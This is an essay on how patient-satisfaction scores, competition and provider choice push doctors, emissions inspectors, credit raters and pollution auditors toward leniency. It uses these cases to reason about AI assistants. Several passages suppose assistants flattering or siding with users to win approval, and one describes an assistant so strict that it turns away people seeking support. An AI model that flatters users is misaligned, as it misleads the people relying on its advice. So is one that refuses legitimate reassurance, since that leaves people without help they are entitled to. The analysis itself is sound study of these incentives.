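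Doctors who prescribe fewer antibiotics can still get high ratings. CIDRAP's *Telemedicine study raises stewardship concerns* (2019) describes a study of children's telemedicine visits in which 93.4% of visits with an antibiotic got five stars, compared with 80.8% of those with no medicine. But pediatricians, who prescribed fewer antibiotics than other doctors, had 50% higher odds of a five-star rating. Longer visits also got better ratings, but only when the doctor had not prescribed an antibiotic, which suggests that parents valued an explanation.

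Doctors may also overestimate how many patients insist on antibiotics. *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?* surveyed people with a cough in several countries, and 95% were satisfied with the consultation. Going without antibiotics lowered satisfaction only among patients who had hoped for them, not among those who had expected or asked for them. Yet clinicians' odds of prescribing antibiotics were 12 times as high when they thought the patient wanted them. Harvard's teachers may have made a similar mistake about strict grading.

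### Do satisfied patients fare worse?

If doctors satisfy patients by giving them unnecessary treatment, satisfied patients' care should cost more, and they might be less healthy. Fenton and colleagues tested this with a national survey of 51,946 American adults, whom they divided into four equal groups by how satisfied they were with their doctors. In the following year, the most satisfied group spent 8.8% more on health care than the least satisfied group and 9.1% more on prescription drugs. They were also more likely to be hospitalized, although somewhat less likely to visit an emergency department. Over an average of almost four years, their risk of dying was 26% higher.

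All these figures are adjusted for age, income, insurance, health, earlier medical spending and many other factors. The adjustments make a large difference, since before them the most satisfied group spent only about 2% more than the least satisfied.

Illness could explain both the satisfaction and the deaths. Seriously ill people depend on their doctors and may be especially grateful to them, and they are also more likely to die. Fenton and colleagues checked this by leaving out people who rated their health as poor and had three or more chronic diseases, and the difference in mortality grew to 44%. This makes the simplest version of that explanation less likely, but doesn't rule out illnesses the survey missed.

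Hays, a survey researcher who took part in a later reanalysis of the same data, also points out that only 21% of the deaths were from causes that health care can prevent. If satisfaction affected only those deaths, it would have to more than double them to raise total mortality by 26%, which is hard to believe. But unnecessary treatment could also kill people in other ways, such as through a complication of surgery, so this objection isn't conclusive. Hays also notes that over half the deaths came more than two years after people had rated their doctors, and that over half of the most satisfied patients reported worse experiences only a year after their ratings, so a single rating is a poor measure of the care someone received over the whole period.

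Mortality also did not rise steadily with satisfaction, as it should if more leniency meant more harm. The two middle groups had almost the same mortality as the least satisfied. Patients reported whether their doctors listened, explained things, showed respect and spent enough time with them, and they rated their care overall, but they did not report whether they had got the treatment they wanted. The study is a reason to doubt that satisfied patients are always better off, but it is weak evidence that pleasing patients raises their risk of death.

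Most other research suggests the opposite. A 2013 review by Doyle and colleagues covered 55 studies of how patients' experience relates to the safety and effectiveness of their care. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* reports that 77% of the results showed a positive association, 22% showed none and less than 1% showed a negative one. (These must be shares of results rather than studies, because one study out of 55 would be almost 2%.) Satisfied patients were more likely to follow their treatment plans and keep appointments, and hospitals with satisfied patients had fewer readmissions. Press Ganey's chief medical officer uses similar findings to defend the surveys, though the company has a stake in them.

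These studies are also mostly observational, and counting positive results in a review gives little information about the size of the effects. But the findings are compatible with those on antibiotics. A hospital with enough attentive nurses will probably have both happier patients and fewer mistakes, so its score is a useful indication of the quality of its care. A doctor there can still raise their own score by giving in to a patient's request. The surveys can therefore be informative when nobody tries to influence them and become less informative once pay depends on them.

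Patients' choices can also reward good care. *Health Care Exceptionalism?* (Chandra et al., 2016) found that hospitals that performed better, for example at keeping heart attack patients alive, had more patients and grew faster. The relationship was stronger among patients with more freedom to choose their hospital, so ambulances taking people to the best hospital nearby probably don't fully explain it.

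Heart attack care is an important counterexample to the idea that people choose badly when they can't assess quality, since few patients can judge a hospital's treatment for themselves. They presumably rely on reputation and their own doctors' advice. They also have little to gain from choosing a hospital with worse survival. Antibiotics are different because the patient wants what a good doctor would refuse. Users of an AI assistant could face both situations if they choose it for its coding ability and then reward it for agreeing with them about a quarrel.

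### The pain questions

HCAHPS originally asked patients whether they had needed medicine for pain. It asked those who had how often their pain was well controlled and how often staff did everything they could to help. As opioid deaths rose, doctors' organizations and members of Congress argued that these questions gave hospitals a reason to overprescribe. Pain is rarely under perfect control after surgery, and doing "everything they could" seems to include giving another dose.

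In July 2016, CMS proposed to stop using the pain management questions in its payment formula, and it finalized the change that November. The American Society of Anesthesiologists' *CMS Removes Pain Management Questions from HCAHPS Survey* (2016) reports that the agency wanted to "eliminate any financial pressure clinicians may feel to overprescribe medications". Pain News Network's *Medicare Pain Questions Being Dropped in 2017* quotes the agency as saying in the same statement that there was "no empirical evidence of such an effect".

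The direct financial pressure had been slight. Pain was one of eight topics in a survey that determined about half a percent of a hospital's Medicare payments, so it was worth roughly $60,000 to a hospital receiving $100 million. But a doctor who hears from an administrator about poor pain scores may not know how little money is involved. The scores were also public, and the anesthesiologists had worried about that as well as about payment. CMS would keep publishing them under the proposal described in the American Hospital Association's *HHS proposes hospital VBP change* (2016).

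CMS then reworded the questions. According to the U.S. Pain Foundation, the new version asked how often staff had talked with patients about how much pain they had and how to treat it. A doctor could score well by explaining why a stronger drug was a bad idea. But CMS dropped these questions from the survey starting with patients discharged in October 2019, and none of the measures in its 2024 list is about pain.

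The best-known study of whether prescribing more opioids raised hospitals' pain scores found no association between the two. Jay Lee's team at the University of Michigan used insurance records for more than 31,000 patients who had surgery at 47 Michigan hospitals between 2012 and 2014, when the original questions counted toward payment. According to HealthExec's *Prescribing more opioids won’t affect HCAHPS scores*, the researchers compared the amount of opioids patients obtained in the 30 days after going home with the hospitals' pain scores. One reason for the result may be that patients had more pills than they wanted. AJMC's *HCAHPS Pain Scores Not Associated With Opioid Prescribing After Surgery* mentions a study in which patients took only 28% of the pills they were prescribed.

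This undermines the claim that hospitals benefited from generous prescribing, but the study measured prescriptions for use at home, while the questions were about pain in the hospital. It also doesn't show that the questions had no effect on doctors, who may have prescribed more because they believed it would help their scores. Nearly half of the doctors in Zgierska's small sample said they had done so.

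A comparison of prescribing before and after CMS changed the formula would be hard to interpret. Opioid prescribing in the United States peaked around 2012, the year scores began to affect payment, and had been falling for several years by the time of the change. Because prescribing fell while the questions still counted toward payment, they are unlikely to have been a major cause of the epidemic. But new guidelines, state laws and publicity about addiction were all reducing prescribing, and could have hidden a modest increase caused by the questions.

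Removing the questions also meant that hospitals lost a standard measure of whether they were leaving patients in pain. A developer that stopped collecting thumbs ratings would lose similar information, since users also give a thumbs-down to answers that are wrong or useless.

### Adjusting the scores and changing the questions

CMS adjusts hospitals' scores to account for differences in the patients they treat. In Fenton's survey, older people were more satisfied than younger ones, and college graduates were less satisfied than people who had not finished high school. Suppose 80% of older patients and 70% of younger ones give top marks at each of two hospitals. If three quarters of the first hospital's patients are older but only a quarter of the second hospital's are, the first will score 77.5% and the second 72.5%, although they are equally good. Weighting the two age groups equally gives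 both hospitals 75%.

This adjustment makes comparisons fairer but doesn't correct for leniency. If the second hospital's doctors start granting every request and satisfaction rises by five points in both age groups, its adjusted score also rises by five points. To remove that advantage, CMS would have to adjust for the treatment patients received, much as Arena adjusts its votes for the length of answers. That would be difficult because an adjustment for antibiotics would also penalize doctors whose patients needed them.

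Another remedy is to ask patients only about things they can judge. The questions that now count toward hospital payments include how often doctors treated patients with courtesy and respect and how often they listened carefully, according to CMS's *Crosswalk of Updated HCAHPS Survey Questions to Person and Community Engagement Domain*. A doctor can do both while refusing a request, but a patient who is refused a referral may well conclude that the doctor didn't listen. Jerant's team used questions of this kind, and ratings still fell after refusals. Asking users whether an assistant was fair would probably have the same problem, since people tend to find sycophantic assistants fair.

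### Teaching doctors to refuse

Doctors can sometimes avoid a flat refusal by writing a prescription that the patient should use only if the illness doesn't improve. *Systematic review of patient-oriented interventions to reduce unnecessary use of antibiotics* lists three trials that compared such delayed prescriptions with immediate antibiotics. Satisfaction was about the same in two of them (96% against 94%, and 93% against 96%) but clearly lower with the delay in the third (77% against 91%).

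That third trial also shows how leniency can sustain demand. Among patients who got antibiotics immediately, 76% believed antibiotics worked for their illness, compared with 46% of those told to wait. People whose infections clear up while taking antibiotics naturally credit the drug. The patients treated immediately also scored higher on the review's measure of seeing a doctor again (83% to 63%), which a company that looked only at retention would count as a success.

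Training doctors has had mixed results. *Reduction of antibiotic prescriptions for acute respiratory tract infections in primary care*, another review of trials, includes one in which 76.3% of patients in the intervention group were very satisfied, compared with 63.2% in the control group. In a different trial, patients of doctors trained in communication took somewhat longer to recover, so prescribing fewer antibiotics may have some drawbacks.

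*Standardized Patient Communication and Low-Value Spinal Imaging* (Fenton, Cipri and colleagues, 2024) tested training meant to reduce unnecessary scans for back pain. Actors trained as instructors visited 25 clinicians three times each, played patients with ordinary back pain, and then coached the clinicians on how to build trust, show empathy and recommend waiting. Another 28 clinicians had no training. Over the next year and a half, patients with back pain had a spinal scan after 15.7% of visits to the trained clinicians and 17.3% of visits to the others. The training had no detectable effect after adjustment for earlier differences between the groups. Patients' ratings were also nearly identical, at 88.6 and 88.8 out of 100.

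The trained clinicians had learned something, since they showed considerably more empathy than the untrained group in a later test visit with an actor. But both groups usually recommended waiting in that visit, so even the untrained clinicians apparently knew how to refuse an unnecessary scan, at least when they knew the patient was an actor. With real patients, a busy schedule, fear of missing a serious illness or the wish to keep a patient happy may have mattered more than skill.

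## Patients who change doctors to get a prescription or a sick note

A patient who doesn't get the prescription they wanted can leave a bad rating or find another doctor. Losing patients costs most doctors money even where nobody collects satisfaction scores.

Researchers usually use "doctor-shopping" to mean getting a controlled drug, such as an opioid, from several prescribers. They disagree about how many prescribers it takes. Australian studies commonly use a threshold of four or more prescribers within 90 days, according to *Impact of Prescription Drug Monitoring Program Implementation on Rates and Characteristics*. *Health Information Technology and Doctor Shopping* mentions a threshold of six within six months. More broadly, the term means looking for a doctor who will give the diagnosis, prescription or certificate the patient wants.

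The narrow kind of doctor-shopping, collecting prescriptions from many doctors, is rare. McDonald and Carlson (2013), in *Estimating the Prevalence of Opioid Diversion by “Doctor Shoppers”*, estimated that 0.7% of Americans who bought prescription opioids in 2008 were doctor-shoppers. These patients averaged 32 prescriptions from 10 prescribers and bought 1.9% of all opioid prescriptions. The broad kind, leaving a strict doctor for a lenient one, is harder to count because these patients look like any others who change doctors. It is also the closer parallel to switching to a more agreeable AI assistant.

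### Choosing a doctor in Norway

Norwegian family doctors decide whether their own patients are too ill to work. An employee with a sick note gets full pay, up to an income ceiling, for as long as a year. Patients can change doctors online twice a year, and most doctors earn about $50 a year for each person on their list, plus fees for visits. A doctor who refuses a sick note therefore risks losing the patient and the income that patient brings, while employers and taxpayers pay for the sick leave that doctors grant.

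Markussen and Røed (2016), in *The Market for Paid Sick Leave*, studied 2.5 million workers and about 6,800 doctors between 2002 and 2010. Because some doctors have sicker patients, they followed the same workers from one doctor to another instead of just counting each doctor's sick notes. One worker's absences may rise after a switch because that worker has fallen ill. But if absences generally rise when workers join a doctor and fall when they leave, that doctor is probably more lenient than the others. The researchers combined these moves into a monthly estimate of each doctor's leniency, adjusting for workers' ages. Workers averaged 1.8 days of certified absence a month, and the strictest and most lenient doctors differed by about 2 days.

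They then examined 394,720 occasions on which a worker picked a new doctor, with an average of about 75 to choose from. They measured each doctor's reputation over the 12 months before the new patient joined. If a doctor's reputation was more lenient by one day a month, the doctor's chance of being chosen rose by 14% relative to that of any given alternative. Two otherwise identical doctors would then split workers about 53 to 47. One day is a large difference, roughly the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles of reputations.

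Leniency mattered more to workers who had received a sick note the month before. For them, a lenient doctor's advantage was 33%, or a split of about 57 to 43. Convenience still mattered far more. Workers were more than five times as likely to choose a doctor within walking distance as one a ten-minute drive away.

Most workers barely distinguished between moderately strict and moderately lenient doctors, but they avoided very strict ones. Only those with a recent sick note clearly favored the most lenient doctors. Similarly, in the experiments with AI assistants, people disliked versions that agreed less than usual but gained little from versions that agreed more.

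Lenient doctors may also be kinder or better listeners, and the estimates do not adjust for that. People with a recent sick note prefer lenient doctors more strongly, which suggests that leniency itself matters, though people who have been ill may also care more about a doctor's manner.

### How doctors responded

Markussen and Røed also tracked how each doctor's leniency changed with local competition. When the share of unfilled places on other local doctors' lists rose by 10 percentage points, a doctor's patients got about 0.02 more days of certified absence a month, an increase of roughly 1%. Doctors also became more lenient when they had more unfilled places of their own.

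A small minority of doctors earn a fixed salary however many patients they have. Doctors who switched between the two kinds of contract approved less sick leave while on a salary, by 3 to 4% of average absence. Only 47 doctors switched, so this estimate is uncertain. If correct, it implies that putting all family doctors on a salary would reduce sick leave by 3 to 4% nationally, and by about 7% in the areas where doctors compete most for patients.

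*Competition and Physician Behaviour* (Brekke, Holmås and colleagues, 2017) compares how often Norwegian family doctors grant sick leave in their own practices and at emergency centers. Many of these doctors work shifts at the centers, where they see whichever patient comes next and have no reason to worry about keeping that patient. The study covers the ten most common acute diagnoses and adjusts for lasting differences among patients and doctors. Doctors whose pay depended on how many patients and visits they had were 12 percentage points more likely to grant sick leave in their own practice than at the center. For salaried doctors, the difference was 7.5 points.

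Brekke and colleagues attribute both differences to competition, which they say financial incentives reinforce. But salaried doctors earn nothing extra by keeping a patient, so their 7.5-point difference could instead reflect sympathy for patients they know, or a habit at emergency centers of leaving sick notes to the patient's regular doctor. The additional 4.5 points among the other doctors are easier to attribute to money.

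Although patients preferred lenient doctors, those doctors had slightly fewer working patients than strict ones. Doctors whose lists were full more than 95% of the time were the strictest, by about 5.5% of average absence. Markussen and Røed think popular doctors could be strict and still fill their lists, while doctors who struggled to attract patients for other reasons compensated by being lenient. Comparing popular and unpopular doctors would therefore not have revealed the demand for leniency.

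The same could happen with AI assistants. Even if users reward flattery, the market leader might flatter less than its rivals, because companies with weaker models would need it more. Norwegian doctors' lists were full more than half the time, and a doctor with a full list has little to gain from pleasing one more patient. AI companies mostly lack this protection because they can usually take on another subscriber.

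### Antibiotics in Taiwan

Taiwan's public insurance sets the prices of medical visits, so clinics can't compete by charging less. In *Health Care Competition and Antibiotic Use in Taiwan* (2015), Bennett, Hung and Lauderdale analyzed 21.5 million visits by 200,000 patients from 1997 to 2005. They measured competition with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of all providers' squared market shares. A township with one clinic scores 1, and a township with four equal clinics scores 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, so a lower score means more competition.

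The researchers compared townships at the 75th and 25th percentiles of this index. The more competitive townships typically had two more hospitals and 49 more clinics. The share of visits in which doctors prescribed antibiotics was 1.2 percentage points higher there, a relative increase of 6.6%.

The estimate hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for population density or compared each township with itself over time. They adjusted for density because townships with many clinics are also crowded, and infections spread faster in crowded places. In a separate analysis of individual visits, the effect shrank by more than half when they compared the same doctor's work in different townships, and by over 80% when they compared patients with the same diagnosis, though it did not disappear. The comparison by diagnosis may be too strict, since a doctor who wants to prescribe an antibiotic can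 choose a diagnosis that justifies it.

Overall, 39% of patients saw the same doctor at their next visit, and those who got an antibiotic were 4.3 percentage points more likely to do so. Among doctors who treated many colds and sore throats, the difference was 14 points. Some of these patients were probably coming back about the same illness. Over the next five visits, the overall difference was only 2 points, so many patients who left without an antibiotic eventually returned.

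Another study from Taiwan, *Antibiotic Regulation and Physician Ownership* (2023), contradicts this one. It covers more than 10 million visits for viral infections, and doctors prescribed antibiotics in 12% of them. Patients who got antibiotics were less likely to return, and doctors with less competition were more likely to prescribe them. Doctors who owned their practice or dispensed drugs themselves also prescribed more, and the number of doses rose with the profit margin. On this account, doctors overprescribed to make money from the drugs, at the risk of losing patients.

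The second study is closer to the question of leniency, because Bennett and colleagues also counted antibiotics that patients needed. A patient whose infection clears up has good reason to return. But effective treatment doesn't easily explain why the difference was larger among doctors who saw more colds and sore throats, which are rarely bacterial. The evidence from Taiwan therefore leaves it uncertain whether patients reward unnecessary antibiotics.

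Demand for antibiotics may also depend on how readily earlier doctors prescribed them. Medical Xpress (2020) describes a study of American urgent care centers, where patients see whichever clinician is available. Patients who happened to see a frequent prescriber of antibiotics later sought care for respiratory infections more often and received more antibiotics, and so did their spouses. If assistants affect their users similarly, a flattering one could raise how much agreement people expect from its rivals.

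### When nurse practitioners gained the right to prescribe

Between 2006 and 2018, 16 US states began allowing nurse practitioners (nurses with at least a master's degree) to prescribe controlled drugs without a doctor's involvement. This gave general practitioners in those states more competitors. *The Effects of Competition on Physician Prescribing* (Currie, Li and Schnell, 2023, revised 2026) compares prescribing before and after the change in 11 of these states with prescribing elsewhere.

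If patients had simply moved to nurse practitioners, general practitioners would have written fewer prescriptions. They wrote more.

| Prescriptions per general practitioner per year | Average in 2010 | Increase after the change | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opioids | 281.6 | 24.2 | 8.6% |
| Controlled anti-anxiety drugs | 145.3 | 10.1 | 6.9% |
| An opioid and a benzodiazepine for the same patient on the same day | 30.6 | 3.9 | 12.7% |

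Benzodiazepines are anti-anxiety drugs, and US guidelines strongly advise against combining them with opioids because the combination can stop a patient's breathing. The estimate for opioids is imprecise, and the data fit anything from almost no increase to nearly 50 more prescriptions a year. Most of the increase came from patients who had not had an opioid in the previous six months.

Currie and colleagues tested several other explanations. Prescribing rose more in counties that already had many nurse practitioners per doctor, as expected if competition was the cause. It did not rise detectably among general surgeons, who hardly compete with nurse practitioners. General practitioners also showed no clear increase in prescriptions for blood pressure or cholesterol, so they probably weren't finding more illness by spending longer with each patient. They had slightly fewer visits from patients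 on Medicare, and those patients were no sicker than before. Payments from drug companies stayed about the same.

Deaths involving prescription opioids rose by 10.3 per million people a year, or about 22%. That is roughly one death for every 4,000 additional opioid prescriptions, although the additional anti-anxiety drugs may have caused some of the deaths. The increase includes the effect of nurse practitioners' own prescribing, but they wrote only a small part of the extra prescriptions.

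A 2020 law review article by McMichael concluded the opposite, that giving nurse practitioners full independence reduced opioid prescribing by doctors. It covered 2011 to 2018, so it missed the earliest years in Currie's data. Currie and colleagues say that differences between the two analyses fully explain the disagreement. Their tests with other specialties and drugs make their case fairly convincing, but the effect of these laws is still disputed.

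### Where competition did not make doctors more lenient

Currie and colleagues argue that competition pushes doctors toward whatever patients who might switch want, which is not always more treatment. They cite a study in which cesarean rates fell after states relaxed their rules for nurse-midwives. Obstetricians may find cesareans quick and well paid, but many patients would rather avoid them. By the same logic, competition among AI assistants should reduce what users dislike, such as invented facts, while preserving any flattery they enjoy.

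Competition can also have opposing effects on doctors that cancel out. A doctor who refuses to refer a patient to a specialist may lose that patient, but a doctor short of patients would also rather treat patients than refer them. Markussen and Røed cite a Norwegian study that found competition had little or no effect on these referrals.

Between 2007 and 2010, Swedish counties began to let patients choose any primary care center and let new centers open freely. *Patient Choice, Entry, and the Quality of Primary Care* (Dietrichson, Ellegård and Kjellsson, 2016) found that the share of patients with a very good or excellent impression of their center rose by about 2.5 percentage points more in the areas most open to new competitors. It found no consistent change in hospital stays that good primary care should prevent.

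*Effects of Competition between Healthcare Providers on Prescription of Antibiotics* (Fogelberg, 2013) found that the same reforms increased antibiotic prescribing without a drop in sick leave. A Swedish government agency, whose report Markussen and Røed cite, found that a 2007 reform of this kind led to about 3.5% more periods of certified sick leave. Patients were slightly happier and got more antibiotics and sick leave, both of which doctors are supposed to ration, but there is little sign that they were healthier.

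### Prescription databases

All US states have created databases that show doctors and pharmacists which controlled drugs a patient has already received, according to *Co-prescription network reveals social dynamics of opioid doctor shopping*. At first, most states let doctors decide whether to check them. NBER's *Do Drug Monitoring Programs Reduce the Misuse of Opioids?* notes that only a small share of doctors did.

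Some states then made checking compulsory. *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare* (Buchmueller and Carey, 2018) found that compulsory checks significantly reduced signs of opioid misuse among Medicare patients, such as having five or more prescribers or pharmacies, while optional databases had no effect. Checks worked better when states required them in a broad range of situations, instead of only when a doctor was suspicious. The evidence on doctor-shopping comes from just eight states, according to the paper's online appendix.

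Two other studies support compulsory checks. *Mandatory Access Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs and Prescription Drug Abuse* measured deaths and admissions for addiction treatment, and again found improvement only where checks were compulsory. Neumark and Savych's *Effects of Opioid-Related Policies on Opioid Utilization, Nature of Medical Care* found that compulsory checks helped reduce opioid use among people injured at work.

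Competition among doctors may help explain why optional databases failed. Looking up a patient takes time, and a doctor who finds a problem may have to refuse a prescription and lose the patient to another doctor who didn't check. Requiring every doctor to check removes part of that disadvantage, as Harvard's limit on A's does for its departments.

But the databases only help against doctor-shopping in the narrow sense of getting drugs from several prescribers. They record the drugs patients received, so a patient who was refused by three doctors and then found a lenient fourth has a single prescriber on record.

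An insurer can also limit a patient to one prescriber or one pharmacy for controlled drugs, as some programs do in Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. A patient can get around this by paying cash, and the limit may do little if the chosen prescriber is the lenient one. *The majority of opioid prescriptions in Israel between 2010 and 2020* cites a California study in which doctor-shoppers got 40% of their total opioid dose from their main provider and 9% from doctors who prescribed to them only once.

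### Audits and comparisons with colleagues

Other remedies focus on the doctor. In February 2001, Taiwan began requiring doctors to have evidence of a bacterial infection before prescribing antibiotics for colds and sore throats, and it audited frequent prescribers. Antibiotic use fell by 16% in 2002 and by another 4% by 2005. Bennett and colleagues found that the link between competition and prescribing also weakened by almost half. Prescribing antibiotics became a riskier way to attract patients, but competition still had some effect.

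A milder approach is to tell doctors how they compare with their colleagues. Meeker and colleagues (2016) tested this in a randomized trial at 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles. Some clinicians got a monthly email telling them whether they were among the 10% who prescribed the fewest unnecessary antibiotics. Over 18 months, their rate of unnecessary prescriptions fell from 19.9% to 3.7%. At practices that used none of the tested measures, it fell from 24.1% to 13.1%, perhaps because clinicians knew that researchers were watching. The comparison with colleagues accounts for only about 5 percentage points of the drop. Asking clinicians to justify each such prescription in the patient's record worked about as well.

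Ranking doctors by patient satisfaction gives them a reason to be lenient, whereas the rankings in these emails used a medical standard. Ranking by a standard requires agreement on what it is. Antibiotics are plainly wrong for a cold, but nobody can say as confidently how many days off someone with back pain should have, or how often an assistant should take the user's side in a quarrel.

### When a refusal does harm

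Strictness can also hurt patients. *Opioid prescription patterns among patients who doctor shop* warns that people who can't get a prescription may turn to riskier sources or more lethal opioids. Someone who buys drugs illegally often doesn't know the dose or even the substance. The paper adds that flagging patients as doctor-shoppers may stigmatize them. It also says there was too little evidence to tell whether databases reduce doctor-shopping or overdoses. That conclusion is more pessimistic than those of the studies of compulsory checks, though the paper also says the effect on prescribing depends on how a database operates.

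A person with cancer or a serious injury may also look like a doctor-shopper after seeing several specialists for good reasons. Untreated pain was part of how the opioid crisis began. According to *Fighting abuse with prescription tracking*, concern in the 1990s that doctors were leaving patients in pain led state medical boards to relax their rules on opioids, just as drug companies were playing down the risk of addiction. To judge whether a remedy worked, researchers therefore need to know what happened to the patients who were refused, as well as whether prescriptions fell.

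If an assistant is so strict that it treats every request for reassurance as a request for flattery, people who need support may take their questions to a worse source.

### Changing assistants is easier than changing doctors

Only about 1% of Norwegian workers changed doctors in a given month, and they strongly preferred a nearby one. Someone who dislikes an AI assistant's answer can ask another assistant the same question in a minute, or start a new conversation with the same assistant and describe the situation more favorably. Even a weak preference for agreement could therefore affect which answer people end up with.

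Easy switching also helps people get an honest second opinion. Fewer people have a reason to shop for an agreeable assistant than for an agreeable doctor, because an undeserved sick note is still useful, while an assistant's undeserved approval is not. The greater risk is that people ask several assistants in good faith and trust the one that agrees with them.

No assistant can see what a rival has already told the user. If one assistant advises against confronting a colleague, the user may leave out the details that led to that advice when asking the next one. A shared record like the prescription databases could supply those details, but it would expose far more than a list of drugs, because people tell assistants about their marriages, health and legal troubles. In the United States, even the police can get access to the prescription databases. A record of conversations would also be hard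 to interpret, since most people who ask for a second opinion are only being careful.

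## Inspectors and auditors paid by those they judge

Leniency is easier to measure when an inspector compares a reading with a legal limit, as in pollution tests of cars and factories, than when a doctor judges whether someone is fit to work. In many places, the car or factory owner chooses and pays the inspector, and can choose a different one next time.

### Emissions tests in New York

New York State licenses private businesses, such as repair shops, car dealers and gas stations, to test cars' emissions. The state sets the price of a test, which was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere in the period researchers studied, so a garage can't attract drivers by charging less. Repairs bring in much more money than tests. A 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, needed an estimated $2,200 of service and repairs a year. A garage that fails a car may gain a repair job, but the driver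 can have the car retested elsewhere and may take all later repairs there too.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Victor Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million car tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. Cars passed 93% of the time. After adjustment for the cars' make, model, age and mileage and for the area, a garage's pass rate was 0.09 percentage points higher for each additional rival within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. Since 7% of cars failed, this means the garage passed about one in every 80 cars that would otherwise have failed. The increase for the first rival was about three times this average, and pass rates kept rising until there were five or six rivals.

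Garages lost business when they failed cars. Owners were 11% less likely to return the next year to a garage that had failed their car, and garages with more rivals were more likely to lose these customers. The data contained no information about owners, so part of the drop could be due to owners scrapping or selling failed cars.

### How the researchers inferred leniency

Bennett's team never saw a mechanic cheat, and garages with many rivals might have passed more cars because they did better repairs. The researchers therefore looked for patterns that leniency would explain better than good repairs would.

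The most persuasive evidence comes from a quirk in the test. The inspector reads a record of faults stored in the car's computer. A mechanic can erase this record by disconnecting the battery, but that also resets several indicators, which stay "unset" until someone has driven the car for a while. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could pass with two unset indicators and newer cars with only one, so the trick worked better on older cars. Each additional rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. It is not obvious why better repairs would help only the older cars. But newer cars also fail less often, which gives garages fewer failures to overlook. This could account for part of the difference, because the comparison pools all the model years on each side of the cutoff.

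Garages also seem to have been lenient mainly with customers they might lose. Owners of luxury cars were less likely than other owners to switch garages when rivals were nearby, and the number of rivals had no detectable effect on whether luxury cars passed.

Another comparison uses facilities that test only their own organization's vehicles, such as those of a police department or a university, and don't compete for customers. Their pass rates should not change with the number of garages nearby. The rates did not rise, which fits the theory, but the estimates imply that they fell by about 0.8 points per nearby garage. Crowded areas must therefore differ in some other way that the adjustments missed, which makes the comparison less convincing.

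New garages responded more strongly to competition than established ones, with a pass rate that rose by an extra 0.22 points per rival, and Bennett and colleagues describe them as leading a "race to the bottom". But without rivals, new garages were almost a full point stricter than established ones, so they would become the more lenient group only with more than four rivals within two blocks, and the average was 1.6.

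The researchers acknowledge that competition may not have caused the leniency. If it did, their estimates imply at least 39,000 undeserved passes in four years, equal to about 2% of all recorded failures. Earlier studies, based on an older test that was easier to manipulate, estimated that garages fraudulently passed 20 to 50% of the cars that should have failed. Most leniency probably doesn't depend on having a rival within two blocks, since drivers can easily go farther. Even a few false passes can matter, because the dirtiest 5% of cars produce about half of all car emissions.

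### Credit ratings after Fitch's growth

A credit rating is an agency's judgment of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, on a scale whose top grade is AAA. The borrower usually pays for the rating, and investors use it for free. Investors used to pay, but the agencies began charging borrowers instead in the early 1970s, around the time cheap photocopying made it easy for subscribers to share ratings.

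Two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), long dominated credit rating. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied how their ratings changed as a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In the typical industry, Fitch's share of bond ratings grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but grew faster in some industries than in others. Companies' ratings from Moody's and S&P rose with Fitch's share of their industry. A 14-percentage-point increase in that share was associated with a one-step upgrade, such as from A− to A, for about one company in five. When Becker and Milbourn followed the same companies over time and adjusted for their finances, the figure was about one in nine.

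The ratings also became less informative. Where Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe. Where Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

Companies could not have caused this just by choosing the most generous agency, because Moody's and S&P rated nearly all publicly issued US corporate bonds whether or not the company paid. Becker and Milbourn suggest that competition reduced the profits an agency could expect from a good reputation, so it had less reason to protect it. An inaccurate rating can also take many years to hurt an agency's reputation, since many bonds run for a decade or two.

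The main objection is that the industries where Fitch grew may have deserved better ratings. Suppose retailers' prospects improved in ways their accounts didn't show, while Fitch happened to be winning retail clients. Moody's and S&P would then have been right to raise retailers' ratings, but the increases would have looked like leniency. Becker and Milbourn adjusted for lasting differences between industries and found that Fitch's growth was unrelated to an industry's profits or borrowing. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, also controlled for industry effects that aren't directly visible in the data, and found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings.

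This seriously weakens the case that competition inflated ratings, especially since the estimate of one company in nine was already only marginally significant. It doesn't explain as easily why ratings predicted defaults less well. A later study of international companies, described by HKUST (2023), supports the original finding, as global agencies' ratings became more inflated after the agencies lost market power. The question remains open, and the evidence for leniency is weaker for credit ratings than for emissions tests.

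Competition may also improve such judgments. Becker and Milbourn cite a study in which S&P's entry into the insurance ratings market improved the ratings, and another that found benefits from competition among stock analysts. Investors who use those analysts' advice pay for it indirectly, and the analysts' short-term predictions soon prove right or wrong. Users of AI assistants also rely on advice they pay for, but those who ask about a marriage or a career may wait as long as a bondholder to learn whether the advice was good.

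### The pollution audits in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily must submit a yearly audit, for which an auditor visits three times to measure pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, but it could not use the same audit firm for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification.

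These safeguards did not work. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the area studied, cost about 40,000. Many auditors must have skipped some measurements and made up the results.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. Their trial covered 473 factories around two large cities in 2009 and 2010. About half of them, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

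1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

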